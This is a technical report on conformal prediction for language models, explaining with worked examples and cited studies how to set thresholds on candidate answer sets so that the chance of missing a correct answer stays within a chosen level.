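# Distribution-free control of miscoverage in sets of language model answers

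## Candidate sets, correct answers and miscoverage

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turn a predictive model's output into a set of possible answers and limit how often the set leaves out the right one. Statisticians and computer scientists developed it for classifiers and numerical forecasts. Since 2023, researchers have also applied it to large language models, whose answers can be fluent but wrong. The methods require questions with known answers, but they don't require knowing how the model works or assuming that its confidence estimates are accurate.

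A set of answers succeeds if at least one of them is correct, and fails otherwise. Suppose a user asks where Abraham Lincoln was born, and the system draws four answers from a language model: Springfield, Illinois; Hodgenville, Kentucky; Louisville, Kentucky; and Vincennes, Indiana. Lincoln was born on a farm at Hodgenville, so if the system returns Springfield and Hodgenville, the set succeeds despite the wrong answer. If it returns Springfield and Louisville, the set fails, even though the model had also generated the correct answer.

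### Terms and the goal

The *prompt*, X, is the text the user sends to the model. The *candidate set*, C(X), contains the answers the system returns for that prompt, and may hold several answers, one, or none. A *correctness check* decides whether a candidate counts as correct. For a multiple-choice question, the check compares letters. For free text, it has to tolerate rewording, and researchers use exact match with a reference answer, a measure of text similarity, or a second model as judge. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) call the check an "admission function" in *Conformal Language Modeling*. Their check for X-ray reports extracts the individual findings from a generated report and compares them with an expert radiologist's.

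*Miscoverage* is the event that no candidate in C(X) passes the check, and *coverage* is the opposite event. An empty set therefore always miscovers. The user chooses a *target level*, α, which is the largest probability of miscoverage that the user will accept, for instance 0.1. The goal is then

P(no correct answer in C(X)) ≤ α.

In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) state the same requirement in terms of coverage. At least one answer in the set must agree with the reference with probability at least 1 − α.

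The system chooses among candidates using a *score*, a number for how poorly a candidate fits the prompt, so lower is better. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model assigns to the answer. The system returns the candidates whose score does not exceed a threshold. The next section derives the rule for setting that threshold from a *calibration set*, a collection of labelled prompts that the developer holds out from training and uses only for this purpose. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes an analyst who loses the guarantee by using the calibration set twice, first to choose whichever of two fitted models has the lower error on it and then to set the threshold.

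The bound on miscoverage is easy to meet on its own. On four-option questions, a system that always returns all four options never miscovers. One that returns all four on a random nine-tenths of prompts, and nothing on the rest, miscovers exactly 10% of the time without consulting a model. Users also want small sets, and the size of the sets depends on the score. Returning every option isn't possible with free text, because there is no complete list of answers. The system can choose only among the answers it has sampled, and sometimes none of them is correct.

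In the basic form, the probability of miscoverage is an average over the draws of both the new prompt and the calibration set. This is *overall miscoverage*, and a rate of 10% overall is compatible with a much higher rate on some kinds of prompt. An unlucky calibration set can yield a bad threshold, so Quach and colleagues set a stricter requirement with a second tolerance, δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the resulting system must keep miscoverage on new prompts within the target. At δ = 0.05, at most one calibration set in twenty would produce a system that exceeds the target.

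Neither form of the guarantee gives the probability that a particular set is correct. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, illustrate this with a problem that has two possible labels and a target of 5%. The method can return either label, both or neither. A set with both labels is certain to be correct and an empty set is certain to be wrong, so the 95% figure does not apply to either of these sets. A person could safely offer odds of 19 to 1 on the set before seeing any data, but might want to withdraw the offer after seeing the set. Similarly, with a target level of 0.1, a user who receives "Springfield or Hodgenville" cannot conclude that this pair has a 90% chance of containing Lincoln's birthplace, because the 90% applies to the procedure that produced the pair.

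### Exchangeability and what "distribution-free" means

The bound holds for an arbitrary model but rests on one assumption, that the calibration prompts and the new one are *exchangeable*. Variables are exchangeable when rearranging them in any way leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Shafer and Vovk explain this with tiles in a bag. Joe observes five numbers in sequence, writes each on a tile, shakes the tiles in a bag and hands it to Bill. Bill finds a 3, two 4s and two 7s, but doesn't know their order. If the sequence is exchangeable, all thirty distinguishable orders are equally likely, so Bill's probability that the last number was a 4 is two in five.

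Suppose there are 99 calibration prompts and one new prompt, and each prompt's correct answer has a score. If the 100 scores are exchangeable and no two tie, the new prompt has a 1 in 100 chance of having the worst score and a 1 in 10 chance of being among the ten worst. This reasoning depends only on the order of the scores, so it holds whatever the shape of their distribution.

Exchangeability is a somewhat weaker condition than the independence that statisticians usually assume. Independent draws from a single source are always exchangeable, but the converse does not hold. For example, the cards in a well-shuffled pack are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, but they are not independent, because if the first card is the ace of spades, the second cannot be.

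Exchangeability can still fail. A company that shuffles a year of customer questions and sets 500 aside for calibration can treat those 500 as exchangeable with the rest. It cannot assume this if it calibrates on January's questions and runs the system in June, after launching a new product. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of such a mismatch in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*. They tested LLaMA-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on four-option exam questions in sixteen subjects, with a target miscoverage of 10%. When the calibration and test questions came from the same subject, coverage stayed close to 90%. When they calibrated on high school computer science and tested on business ethics, coverage fell to about 83%, so miscoverage was about 17%. The deviations were smaller between related subjects, such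 as anatomy and clinical knowledge. LLaMA-13B is old and weak by present standards, but the mismatch would remain with a better model because it comes from the questions.

"Distribution-free" has a narrower meaning than the term may suggest. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use it for methods that are agnostic to the model, agnostic to the data distribution, and valid in finite samples. These methods don't require the scores to follow a normal distribution, their distribution to be smooth, or the model to approximate the truth. The bound on overall miscoverage holds for a calibration set of any size. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) explains that this suits language models in particular because the distribution of language data is hard to characterize, so any specific assumption about it would be difficult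 to defend.

Distribution-free methods still assume exchangeability, which is an assumption about the joint distribution of the data, though not about its shape. The method also needs labels. If the correctness check accepts wrong answers, the bound applies to the answers the check accepts, whether or not they are correct, and the user may not know. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates show that without conditions such as smoothness, some other statistical questions become harder or impossible to answer, including, in general, whether coverage holds for each individual prompt.

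### Why the model's stated confidence is not enough

A model's stated confidence is not guaranteed to match how often it is right, so the simpler method of accepting a single answer whenever the model reports 90% confidence offers no guarantee about the error rate. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, then state its probability of success on each. The model was highly overconfident. Models can also be underconfident, so a user cannot simply subtract a margin. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of stated confidence on multiple-choice questions, found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on all four question types. Two models did better on the test than the human tester, and newer models were not always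 better calibrated than older ones.

A model's internal probabilities have a similar defect. For LLaMA-13B, Kumar and colleagues found that the average gap between probability and accuracy was modest, from 1% in high school biology to 7% in marketing. But at particular confidence levels the gap was significant for most subjects, and no theorem bounds it.

A model's confidence, with its direction reversed, can still serve as the score in conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates present as a way of converting "any heuristic notion of uncertainty" into a rigorous one. Calibration uses only the order of the scores, so squaring a non-negative score changes no prediction set, as Shafer and Vovk note. Exaggeration alone, such as reporting 95% where 50% would be accurate, therefore does no harm as long as the model's higher numbers tend to go with its correct answers. Khaitan and colleagues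 observed roughly this pattern. The model's probabilities were badly off, but more often than not it gave higher probabilities to the conjectures it resolved than to those it did not.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of how six frontier models misjudge an author's age, reports a worse case. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. If that confidence were used as the score, the conformal bound would still hold under exchangeability, provided the candidates included enough correct answers to make the target reachable. However, the sets would have to be large because the score could not separate right answers from wrong ones.

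### Covering an answer and filtering claims

The literature uses the phrase "conformal factuality" for two different events. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, use it for the event defined above, that a set of sampled answers contains at least one correct answer. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), who proposed the phrase, use it in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* for the event that a single returned text is true, meaning that a reference text entails it. Their system splits the model's output into claims, scores them, and removes the least certain ones until everything that remains is true with probability at least 1 − α. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) restates the condition claim by claim, so that each retained claim must follow from the body of true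 claims.

The shared name has a mathematical reason. Mohri and Hashimoto also use the question of Lincoln's birthplace, with "Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky" as the reference. Take the output "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" and the set of all statements that imply it. The reference belongs to that set, which is what it means for the output to be correct. The output thus represents a very large set that nobody writes out, and the usual conformal argument applies to whether this set covers the reference.

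For the user, though, the two guarantees differ in that adding an answer to a candidate set can only lower the risk of miscoverage, while adding a claim to a filtered text can only raise the risk of a falsehood. An empty candidate set always fails, but an empty text counts as correct because it makes no claim. A candidate set containing Springfield and Hodgenville succeeds because one of them is the correct birthplace, but a text asserting that both are would fail.

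Mohri and Hashimoto object that sets of sequences are difficult to interpret and act on, and Li and colleagues reply that removing claims may leave a text too vague to be informative. Both objections are fair, and which matters more depends on the use. A candidate set suits a short question when somebody can choose among the options, as a physician does with a differential diagnosis. Filtering is better suited to a long biography with one wrong date. Quach and colleagues use both candidate sets and filtering in one paper, with a separate correctness check and a separate calibration for fragments of an answer. From here on, this report covers candidate sets and the event that a set contains no correct answer.

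### From support vectors to language models

The idea goes back to Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, who wanted to measure confidence in the predictions of a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on a few of its training examples. In *Learning by Transduction* (1998), they assumed only that the examples were independent draws from one unknown continuous distribution. Their method tried each possible label on the new example and measured how unusual the example then looked among the others. In a trial on handwritten 2s and 7s, it made five errors in a hundred, while the ordinary support vector machine made one. They then attached their confidence measure to the ordinary machine's predictions instead.

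Refitting the model for each label is laborious, and impractical for a model that takes months to train. The version now in general use fits the model once and calibrates on separate examples. Papadopoulos, Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced it in 2002. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, Glenn Shafer coined the name "conformal predictor" on December 1, 2003.

Early applications to language dealt with text classification and single tokens, the word fragments that a model emits one at a time. In 2023 Kumar and colleagues applied the method to a large language model's answers to questions with four options known in advance. Quach and colleagues applied it to free text the same year. Since no system can list every possible answer to an open question, they calibrated the sampling, including when the system stops drawing new answers.

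## Setting the threshold from labelled examples

Split conformal prediction, the commonly used version, sets the threshold from the scores of the correct answers to the calibration prompts. The developer starts with a trained model, a fixed score function, a target level α, and n calibration prompts that were not used to build the model or the score function. "Split" refers to this separation of the data. The procedure then has three steps.

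1. For each calibration prompt, compute the score of the correct answer.
2. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number if necessary.
3. For a new prompt, score every candidate and return those whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If several candidates for a calibration prompt pass the correctness check, only the lowest of their scores is used to set the threshold, because the set needs to contain only one of them. The scores of wrong answers do not affect the threshold and matter only in the third step, where a wrong answer with a low score makes the set larger.

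With few examples, k can exceed n. For 9 examples and a target of 5%, k is 10, but there are only 9 scores. The threshold is then infinite, and the system has to return every candidate. A finite threshold requires α to be at least 1/(n + 1), which means at least 9 examples for a target of 10%, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%.

### An example with nine questions

Take nine calibration questions with four options each, and a target of 20%. Then (n + 1)(1 − α) = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so k = 8. Let the score be one minus the probability that the model assigns to an option, and suppose the nine correct options have these scores, in order:

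0.03, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.27, 0.41, 0.55, 0.72, 0.94

The eighth smallest is 0.72, so the system will return every option that the model gives a probability of at least 28%. This threshold would have missed the correct option on one of the nine questions, where the model gave it only 6%.

On a new question, the model gives 46% to A, 31% to B, 15% to C and 8% to D. The scores are 0.54, 0.69, 0.85 and 0.92, and the system returns A and B. If the model had given 90% to A, the system would have returned A alone. If it had given 27%, 26%, 24% and 23%, no option would have reached 28% and the set would have been empty. But the model is close to guessing in that case, so a cautious system ought to return more options. The 20% bound allows for empty sets, but they are a defect of this score, and other scores avoid them.

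The system can also run the third step one candidate at a time. It counts the calibration scores that are at least as high as the candidate's, adds one, and divides by n + 1. For option B, two calibration scores (0.72 and 0.94) are at least 0.69, which gives 3/10. For option C, only 0.94 qualifies, which gives 2/10. The system keeps a candidate if the result is greater than α, so it keeps B and drops C. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues call this result the conformal p-value and prove that it always yields the same set as the threshold. A small value means that correct answers rarely fit their prompts as badly as this candidate does.

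### Why the bound holds

The correct answer to the new prompt also has a score, though nobody knows which candidate is correct. The set contains the correct answer if and only if this score is no higher than the threshold. In the example, the miscoverage rate is therefore how often the tenth score exceeds the eighth smallest of the other nine.

We first assume that no two scores tie, and rank all ten from smallest to largest. If the new score is among the eight smallest, at most seven calibration scores lie below it, so the eighth smallest calibration score lies above it and the set covers. Otherwise, at least eight calibration scores lie below it and the set misses. Exchangeability makes all ten ranks equally likely, so the probability of coverage is exactly 8/10.

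For general n the same argument gives

P(coverage) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). Rounding up adds less than one to k, so coverage is also below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Lei and colleagues proved a bound of this form in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016). With 100 calibration prompts and a target of 10%, k is 91 and coverage is 91/101, or 90.1%. The method therefore does not reach its target by being far more cautious than necessary. A poor model still leads to large sets, but the sets are only as large as that model and score require for 90% coverage.

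Tied scores can push coverage above the upper bound, but the lower bound still holds. If a model states its confidence on a five-point scale, many candidates will score exactly at the threshold, and the system returns them all. In the extreme case, every candidate has the same score, so the system returns everything and coverage is 100%. Angelopoulos and Bates note that a user can always break ties by adding a tiny amount of random noise to the scores.

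The bound fails without the n + 1 in the formula. Suppose we instead chose the lowest threshold that misses at most a fraction α of the calibration prompts. With ten prompts and a miscoverage target of 20%, this uncorrected rule permits two misses and picks the eighth smallest score. The new score is equally likely to have any rank among the eleven, so coverage is 8/11, or 73%. The conformal rule picks the ninth smallest, for coverage of 9/11, or 82%. With a thousand prompts and a target of 10%, the uncorrected rule gives 89.9% coverage, so the correction matters mainly when labels are scarce.

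The proof also requires the score function to treat the calibration prompts and the new prompt alike. If the model was trained on the calibration questions, it will tend to give their correct answers unusually good scores, and the threshold will be too strict for questions it wasn't trained on. A public benchmark that was in the model's training data is therefore a bad calibration set.

### The same rule as a count of misses

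The threshold can also be found by counting errors, a version that extends to other kinds of error. Write misses(λ) for the number of calibration prompts whose correct answer scores above a threshold λ. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, propose a rule that, for miscoverage, comes down to choosing the smallest λ for which

(misses(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The added one counts the new prompt as a miss, which is the worst case. In the example with nine questions, a threshold of 0.72 has one miss, and (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2 meets the target. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 produces a second miss, and (2 + 1)/10 = 0.3, which is too high. The rule therefore picks 0.72, as before.

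This agreement holds in general. If there are no ties, setting λ at the j-th smallest score leaves n − j misses. The condition becomes n − j + 1 ≤ α(n + 1), or equivalently j ≥ (n + 1)(1 − α), and the smallest whole number j that satisfies it is k.

The proof for the miss-counting rule compares the developer with an observer who can see all n + 1 scores, including the new one, and who picks the smallest threshold that misses at most a fraction α of the n + 1 prompts. The observer's choice does not depend on the order of the prompts. Given the whole collection, the new prompt is equally likely to be any of them, so the observer's threshold misses it with probability at most α. The developer cannot see the new score and always counts it as a miss, so the developer's threshold is never lower than the observer's. Since a higher threshold can only add candidates, the developer's probability of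 a miss is also at most α.

This argument also works for losses other than hit or miss. If a question has several correct answers, for example, the loss could be the fraction of them that the set leaves out. The loss must have a known maximum, B, and must never increase as the threshold rises. For each threshold, the developer adds B to the sum of the calibration losses and divides the total by n + 1, then chooses the smallest threshold at which the result is at most α. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on images of gut polyps, with the share of polyp pixels outside the predicted region as the loss and a target of 10%. They calibrated on 1,000 images and repeated the experiment over 1,000 random splits of the data. The loss averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points between splits, so many individual splits exceeded the target even though the average met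 it.

The condition that the loss never rises with the threshold is easy to break by accident. Suppose a designer decides that four or more answers are too many to show a user and has the system return none instead. Raising the threshold can then turn a set of three answers that included the correct one into an empty set. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the rule's expected loss can be arbitrarily close to B. They fix this by replacing the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any higher one. This restores the guarantee but is useful only when the original loss nearly satisfies the condition.

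*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows how to relax the condition that losses only fall by splitting the proof into two parts. The first part shows that the chosen threshold is stable for such losses, where stability is defined by comparing it with the threshold that all n + 1 examples would give. The second shows that stability is enough to control the loss. A loss that sometimes rises can therefore still have a guarantee if stability can be proved another way.

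The theorem in *Conformal Risk Control* also assumes that the most lenient threshold keeps the loss within the target on every example. This holds for four-option questions, because the full set of options always contains the correct answer, but it can fail for answers sampled from a model.

### How coverage varies between calibration sets

The guarantee averages over calibration sets as well as prompts, but a developer usually draws one calibration set, fixes one threshold and runs the system on thousands of prompts. Coverage over those prompts can be above or below the average.

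When prompts are independent and scores come from a continuous distribution, the spread of coverage has an exact form. Once the threshold is fixed, coverage is the proportion of all future prompts whose correct answer scores no higher than the threshold. This is the threshold's percentile in the population of such scores. The percentiles of the n calibration scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution. Since the threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, coverage is the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers, which follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. This distribution depends only on n and k, not on the model or the score. Angelopoulos and Bates credit the result to Vladimir Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012).

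The mean of the Beta distribution is k/(n + 1), the same figure the rank argument gives. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only this mean, while the lower tail determines how often a developer draws a bad calibration set. In the example with nine questions, the distribution is Beta(8, 2). Average coverage is 80%, but coverage is below 80% for 44% of calibration sets and below 60% for 7%. The following figures compare 100 and 1,000 calibration prompts at a miscoverage target of 10%.

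| | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of coverage | Beta(91, 10) | Beta(901, 100) |
| Average coverage | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| Standard deviation | 3.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Range for the middle 90% of calibration sets | 84.8% to 94.5% | 88.4% to 91.5% |
| Chance that coverage is below 90% | 45% | 48% |
| Chance that coverage is below 85% | 5.5% | under 0.001% |

Ten times as many labels shrink the spread of coverage by a factor of about three, so any shortfall below 90% tends to be smaller. A shortfall is no less likely, however, because the distribution stays centred near the target and nearly half of it always lies below. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration prompts as a rough guideline for most purposes, since coverage is then typically between 88% and 92%.

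Coverage measured on a test set varies still more, because the test set is also finite. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) describes this as an extra layer of randomness on top of the Beta distribution. Under Angelopoulos and Bates's formula for the combined effect, measured coverage has a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 calibration prompts and 100 test prompts, compared with 0.9 for true coverage. A measured value of 86% would therefore not be unusual or suggest a software fault.

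These results require prompts drawn independently from one source, a stronger condition than exchangeability. Suppose a developer shuffles a fixed pool of 101 distinct prompts and calibrates on the first 100. The prompts are exchangeable, so coverage averaged over shuffles is still at least 90%. But the 100 calibration prompts determine which prompt is left, and the set for that prompt either covers or doesn't, so coverage given the calibration set is 0 or 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that, under exchangeability alone, the distribution of calibration scores need not converge to the true distribution as the number of scores grows.

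The results are also specific to the split version of the method. In full conformal prediction, where the score function is refitted with each possible answer, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score that leads to zero coverage for close to a fraction α of large data sets. With a miscoverage target of 10%, roughly one developer in ten would have a system that always misses, even though average coverage across developers would still be 90%. The score is contrived and practical scores may behave well, but the example shows that an average guarantee can give a single developer little assurance.

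### Guarantees for one calibration set

The stricter guarantee addresses this problem with its second tolerance, δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration draw, the system's true miss rate is at most α. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* relates both kinds of guarantee to two long-established types of tolerance region in classical statistics, one that contains a given share of a population on average and one that contains it with a stated probability.

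Two papers developed the stricter kind of guarantee for machine learning models. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) covers losses that cannot rise as the sets grow. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) drops that condition and chooses the threshold through a series of hypothesis tests. Both methods assume independent calibration prompts, and both can use the same test for miscoverage.

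Choose one threshold before looking at the calibration data, and let R be its true miss rate. Each calibration prompt is a miss with probability R, independently of the others, so the number of misses M follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability R. The developer wants evidence that R is at most α, so the null hypothesis is that R exceeds α. If the null hypothesis is true, a small number of misses is a fluke. The probability of m or fewer misses falls as R rises, so it is largest at the boundary, where R equals α. Therefore, under the null hypothesis,

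P(M ≤ m) ≤ P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ m) = Σ C(n, j) α^j (1 − α)^(n − j), summing over j from 0 to m,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j prompts out of n. The right-hand side, evaluated at the number of misses the developer actually observed, is the p-value. The developer accepts the threshold if the p-value is at most δ. A threshold whose true miss rate exceeds α then has a probability of at most δ of passing.

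With n = 100, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, four misses give a p-value of 0.024 and five give 0.058, so the threshold may miss on at most four of the 100 examples. The averaged guarantee allows nine misses, since (9 + 1)/101 is just under 0.1. But nine misses are almost no evidence that a particular threshold's true miss rate is below 10%, because a true miss rate of 10% would produce nine or fewer misses almost half the time (p = 0.45).

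The p-value above is exact for hit-or-miss losses. The literature also uses weaker p-values that work for any loss between 0 and 1. The simplest comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value. It equals exp(−2n(α − r)²), where r is the observed miss rate and is below α. At α = 0.1, with 100 prompts and no misses, it is e^(−2), or about 0.14, which is too large to certify any threshold at δ = 0.05. Certifying a threshold with this p-value requires at least 150 prompts without a miss, compared with 29 for the binomial p-value. *Learn then Test* mostly uses the stronger Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, which is the smaller of a tighter Hoeffding bound and e (about 2.72) times the binomial tail. The numbers of misses that each rule permits at α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 are as follows.

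| Rule | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged guarantee (no δ) | 9 | 99 |
| Binomial p-value | 4 | 84 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value | 3 | 80 |
| Simple Hoeffding p-value | none certified | 61 |

Bates and colleagues advise using the exact binomial calculation whenever the loss is binary. As the table shows, a developer who instead takes a general-purpose p-value from a software library can lose much of the value of the labels.

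The stricter guarantee leads to larger sets. Permitting four misses instead of nine moves the threshold from the 91st smallest calibration score to the 96th, and raises average coverage from 90.1% to 95.0%. With 1,000 prompts, the permitted misses fall from 99 to 84, and average coverage rises only to 91.5%. Someone who calibrates once and then runs the system for a year has reason to accept the larger sets, because results for the whole year depend on one draw of calibration prompts. With several thousand labels, the difference is too small to matter much.

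### Testing many thresholds

The binomial test assumes that the developer chose the threshold before seeing the calibration data. Developers usually want to use the data to choose it, since the strictest threshold that passes gives the smallest sets. But trying many thresholds and keeping any that passes is risky, because each bad threshold could pass by luck. If twenty bad thresholds each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Tests on a single calibration set are not independent, since neighbouring thresholds miss mostly the same prompts, but without further information a developer cannot rely on this dependence to keep the chance of accepting a bad threshold at 5%.

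The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides δ by the number of thresholds. The chance that at least one bad threshold passes is at most the sum of the individual chances, so it stays within δ however the tests depend on one another. Each test quickly becomes stricter as the number of thresholds grows. With 100 calibration prompts, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a developer who tests ten thresholds can accept only those with at most two misses. The limit is one miss for a hundred thresholds and zero for a thousand. With two thousand, even a threshold with no misses is rejected.

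For a single threshold on the score, no such correction is necessary if the developer tests in the right order. The developer tests each threshold at the full level δ, moving from the most lenient to stricter ones, and stops at the first failure. The true miss rate rises along this sequence, so every threshold after the first bad one is also bad. The developer can therefore end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ, however many thresholds come after it.

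Bates and colleagues use the same reasoning in their method. At each threshold, they compute an upper confidence bound that the true miss rate exceeds with probability at most δ. They then pick the smallest threshold such that the bound is below α there and at every higher threshold. In the running example, this selects the 96th smallest score, which gives four misses. The Beta distribution provides an independent check. Coverage at the 96th smallest of 100 scores follows Beta(96, 5), so it is below 90% with probability 0.024, the same as the p-value for four misses. At the 95th smallest, that probability is 0.058, which is above δ.

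*Learn then Test* generalizes the ordered search and calls it fixed sequence testing. The miss rate no longer has to rise along the list, because the argument about the first bad threshold holds for any order that the developer fixes in advance. A poor order only makes the search less efficient. If a bad threshold comes early, the search will probably stop there and never reach the good ones after it. A developer who doesn't know where the good thresholds lie can start the search at several points and divide δ among them.

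The output is a list of certified thresholds, and with probability at least 1 − δ every threshold on it has a true miss rate of at most α. The developer may choose any of them, even by comparing set sizes on the same calibration data. This reuse is safe because the guarantee covers the whole list at once, though it would ordinarily invalidate a conformal guarantee. If the list is empty, the developer needs more labels, a better model or a weaker target.

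Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow each entry on the list to be a combination of several settings. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) states the procedure this way, with one hypothesis for each combination of thresholds. Combinations have no natural order from lenient to strict, so the developer must either correct for multiple tests, which reduces their power, or use separate data to find a promising order.

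## Scoring the answers, and the size of the sets

The proof uses only the order of the scores, so the bound holds for any scoring function the developer fixes before calibration. However, a poor scoring function leads to larger sets.

Random scores can meet the miscoverage target, so a useful score has to produce smaller sets than they do. Suppose the system ignores the question and gives each of four options a random number between 0 and 1, with a miscoverage target of 10%. The correct options in the calibration set also have random scores, so with many calibration questions the threshold is close to 0.9. Each option of a new question then has about a 90% chance of falling below the threshold and being included in the set. This meets the target for the correct option, but each wrong option is included just as often, so the average set holds about 3.6 of the four options. About 66% of the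 sets contain every option (0.9^4 = 0.656), and fewer than one in 200 contains exactly one.

### Scores from option probabilities

The examples so far used one minus the probability that the model assigns to an option:

s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x).

Sadinle and colleagues showed in 2019 that this score gives the smallest average set if p is the true probability of each option (recounted in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, Wang, Sun and Dobriban, 2025). Adding option y to the set for question x makes the set larger by one and raises its coverage by p(y | x). The average set is therefore smallest if we take the most probable options across all questions until coverage reaches 90%, which a single cutoff on p does.

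A language model's probabilities are not the true ones, so its sets may be larger than the optimum. A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw option scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This keeps the order of the options within each question, but it can change how options from different questions rank against each other, and therefore change the sets.

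A second score adds up probability down the ranking:

s(x, y) = (total probability of the options ranked above y) + u · p(y | x),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. For a simple example, fix u at 1. Options with probabilities of 46%, 31%, 15% and 8% then score 0.46, 0.77, 0.92 and 1.00. If the model is close to guessing, with 27%, 26%, 24% and 23%, the scores are 0.27, 0.53, 0.77 and 1.00. At a threshold of 0.80, the system returns two options for the first question and three for the second, for which the cutoff of 28% in the nine-question example returned none. This score has the opposite defect when the model is confident. An option with a probability of 95% scores 0.95, which exceeds the threshold, so the set is empty. The developer can prevent this by always returning the top option, which never lowers coverage.

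When there are many options, the small probabilities far down the ranking are unreliable. A regularized version of the cumulative score therefore adds a penalty for each place below a chosen rank.

### Scores from repeated answers

Some commercial models return text but no probabilities. The developer can instead ask the same question m times and count how often each answer recurs:

s(x, y) = 1 − (number of samples that give y)/m.

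Su and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, used frequency only to rank answers, because estimating a probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes at least 9,604 samples. Even the ranking is coarse. With 20 samples the score has only 21 possible values, so many answers tie. Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, a review of 106 studies, describe how Su and colleagues separated the ties with two further quantities:

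s(x, y) = −F(y) + λ₁H − λ₂S(y).

F is the answer's frequency, H measures how widely the samples for the prompt are spread, and S is the answer's similarity to the most frequent one. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms. H is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it affects only comparisons between prompts. In tests on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the method's coverage was 70.3% against a target of 70%, and its sets contained an average of 1.11 answers across two data sets.

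Yang and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, tested whether frequency can replace probability. They drew 20 answers per question from six open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They measured how well the spread of the samples, or of the model's own probabilities, separated questions the model got right from those it got wrong. They scored this by AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer has more uncertainty than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, the AUROC was 0.673 for samples and 0.661 for probabilities. On the medical questions of MedQA, it was 0.598 for samples and 0.599 for probabilities. Yang and Liu conclude that frequency generally does better, but differences this small suggest that the two are about equal.

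The comparison concerns uncertainty about a whole question, so it does not establish which score gives smaller sets. Ashby and colleagues report sets that average 98.3% coverage and 4.38 options, in a table that uses a 90% target where possible. Ties would push coverage above the target like this. Yang and Liu's written proof mistakenly rounds (n + 1)(1 − α) down instead of up, which gives 89.1% coverage with 100 calibration questions and a 10% miscoverage target.

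When a question has several correct options, *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control* (2025) adds their frequencies together during calibration. On a new question, the system doesn't know which options are correct, so it has to score each one separately. If two correct options each appear in 9 of 20 samples, their combined score is 0.10, but each scores 0.55 individually. Calibrating on the combined score makes the threshold too strict. Calibrating on the lowest individual score among the correct options avoids this problem.

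Frequency also fails when correct answers differ in wording. Suppose ten samples for the Lincoln question contain "Springfield, Illinois" four times, "Hodgenville, Kentucky" three times, "Hodgenville" twice and "near Hodgenville" once. Counted as strings, Springfield leads. Counted by meaning, Hodgenville leads by six to four. ConU, a method from 2024, first groups the samples by meaning into K groups and then scores each answer by

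U(y) = 1 − λF(y) − (1 − λ)(1/K) Σ S(y, c)F(c), summing over the groups c.

Here F is the share of samples in a group, S is similarity in meaning, and λ balances the two terms. An answer scores well if its group is large or if it resembles other large groups. A second model judges which answers mean the same thing. Its errors can make the sets larger, but the bound still holds if the system groups calibration and new samples in the same way. Across seven models and four data sets, Ashby and colleagues report average coverage of 92.0% and an average set size of 2.53 answers. On MMLU, with a 90% coverage target, ConU had the smallest average set of the nine methods they compared.

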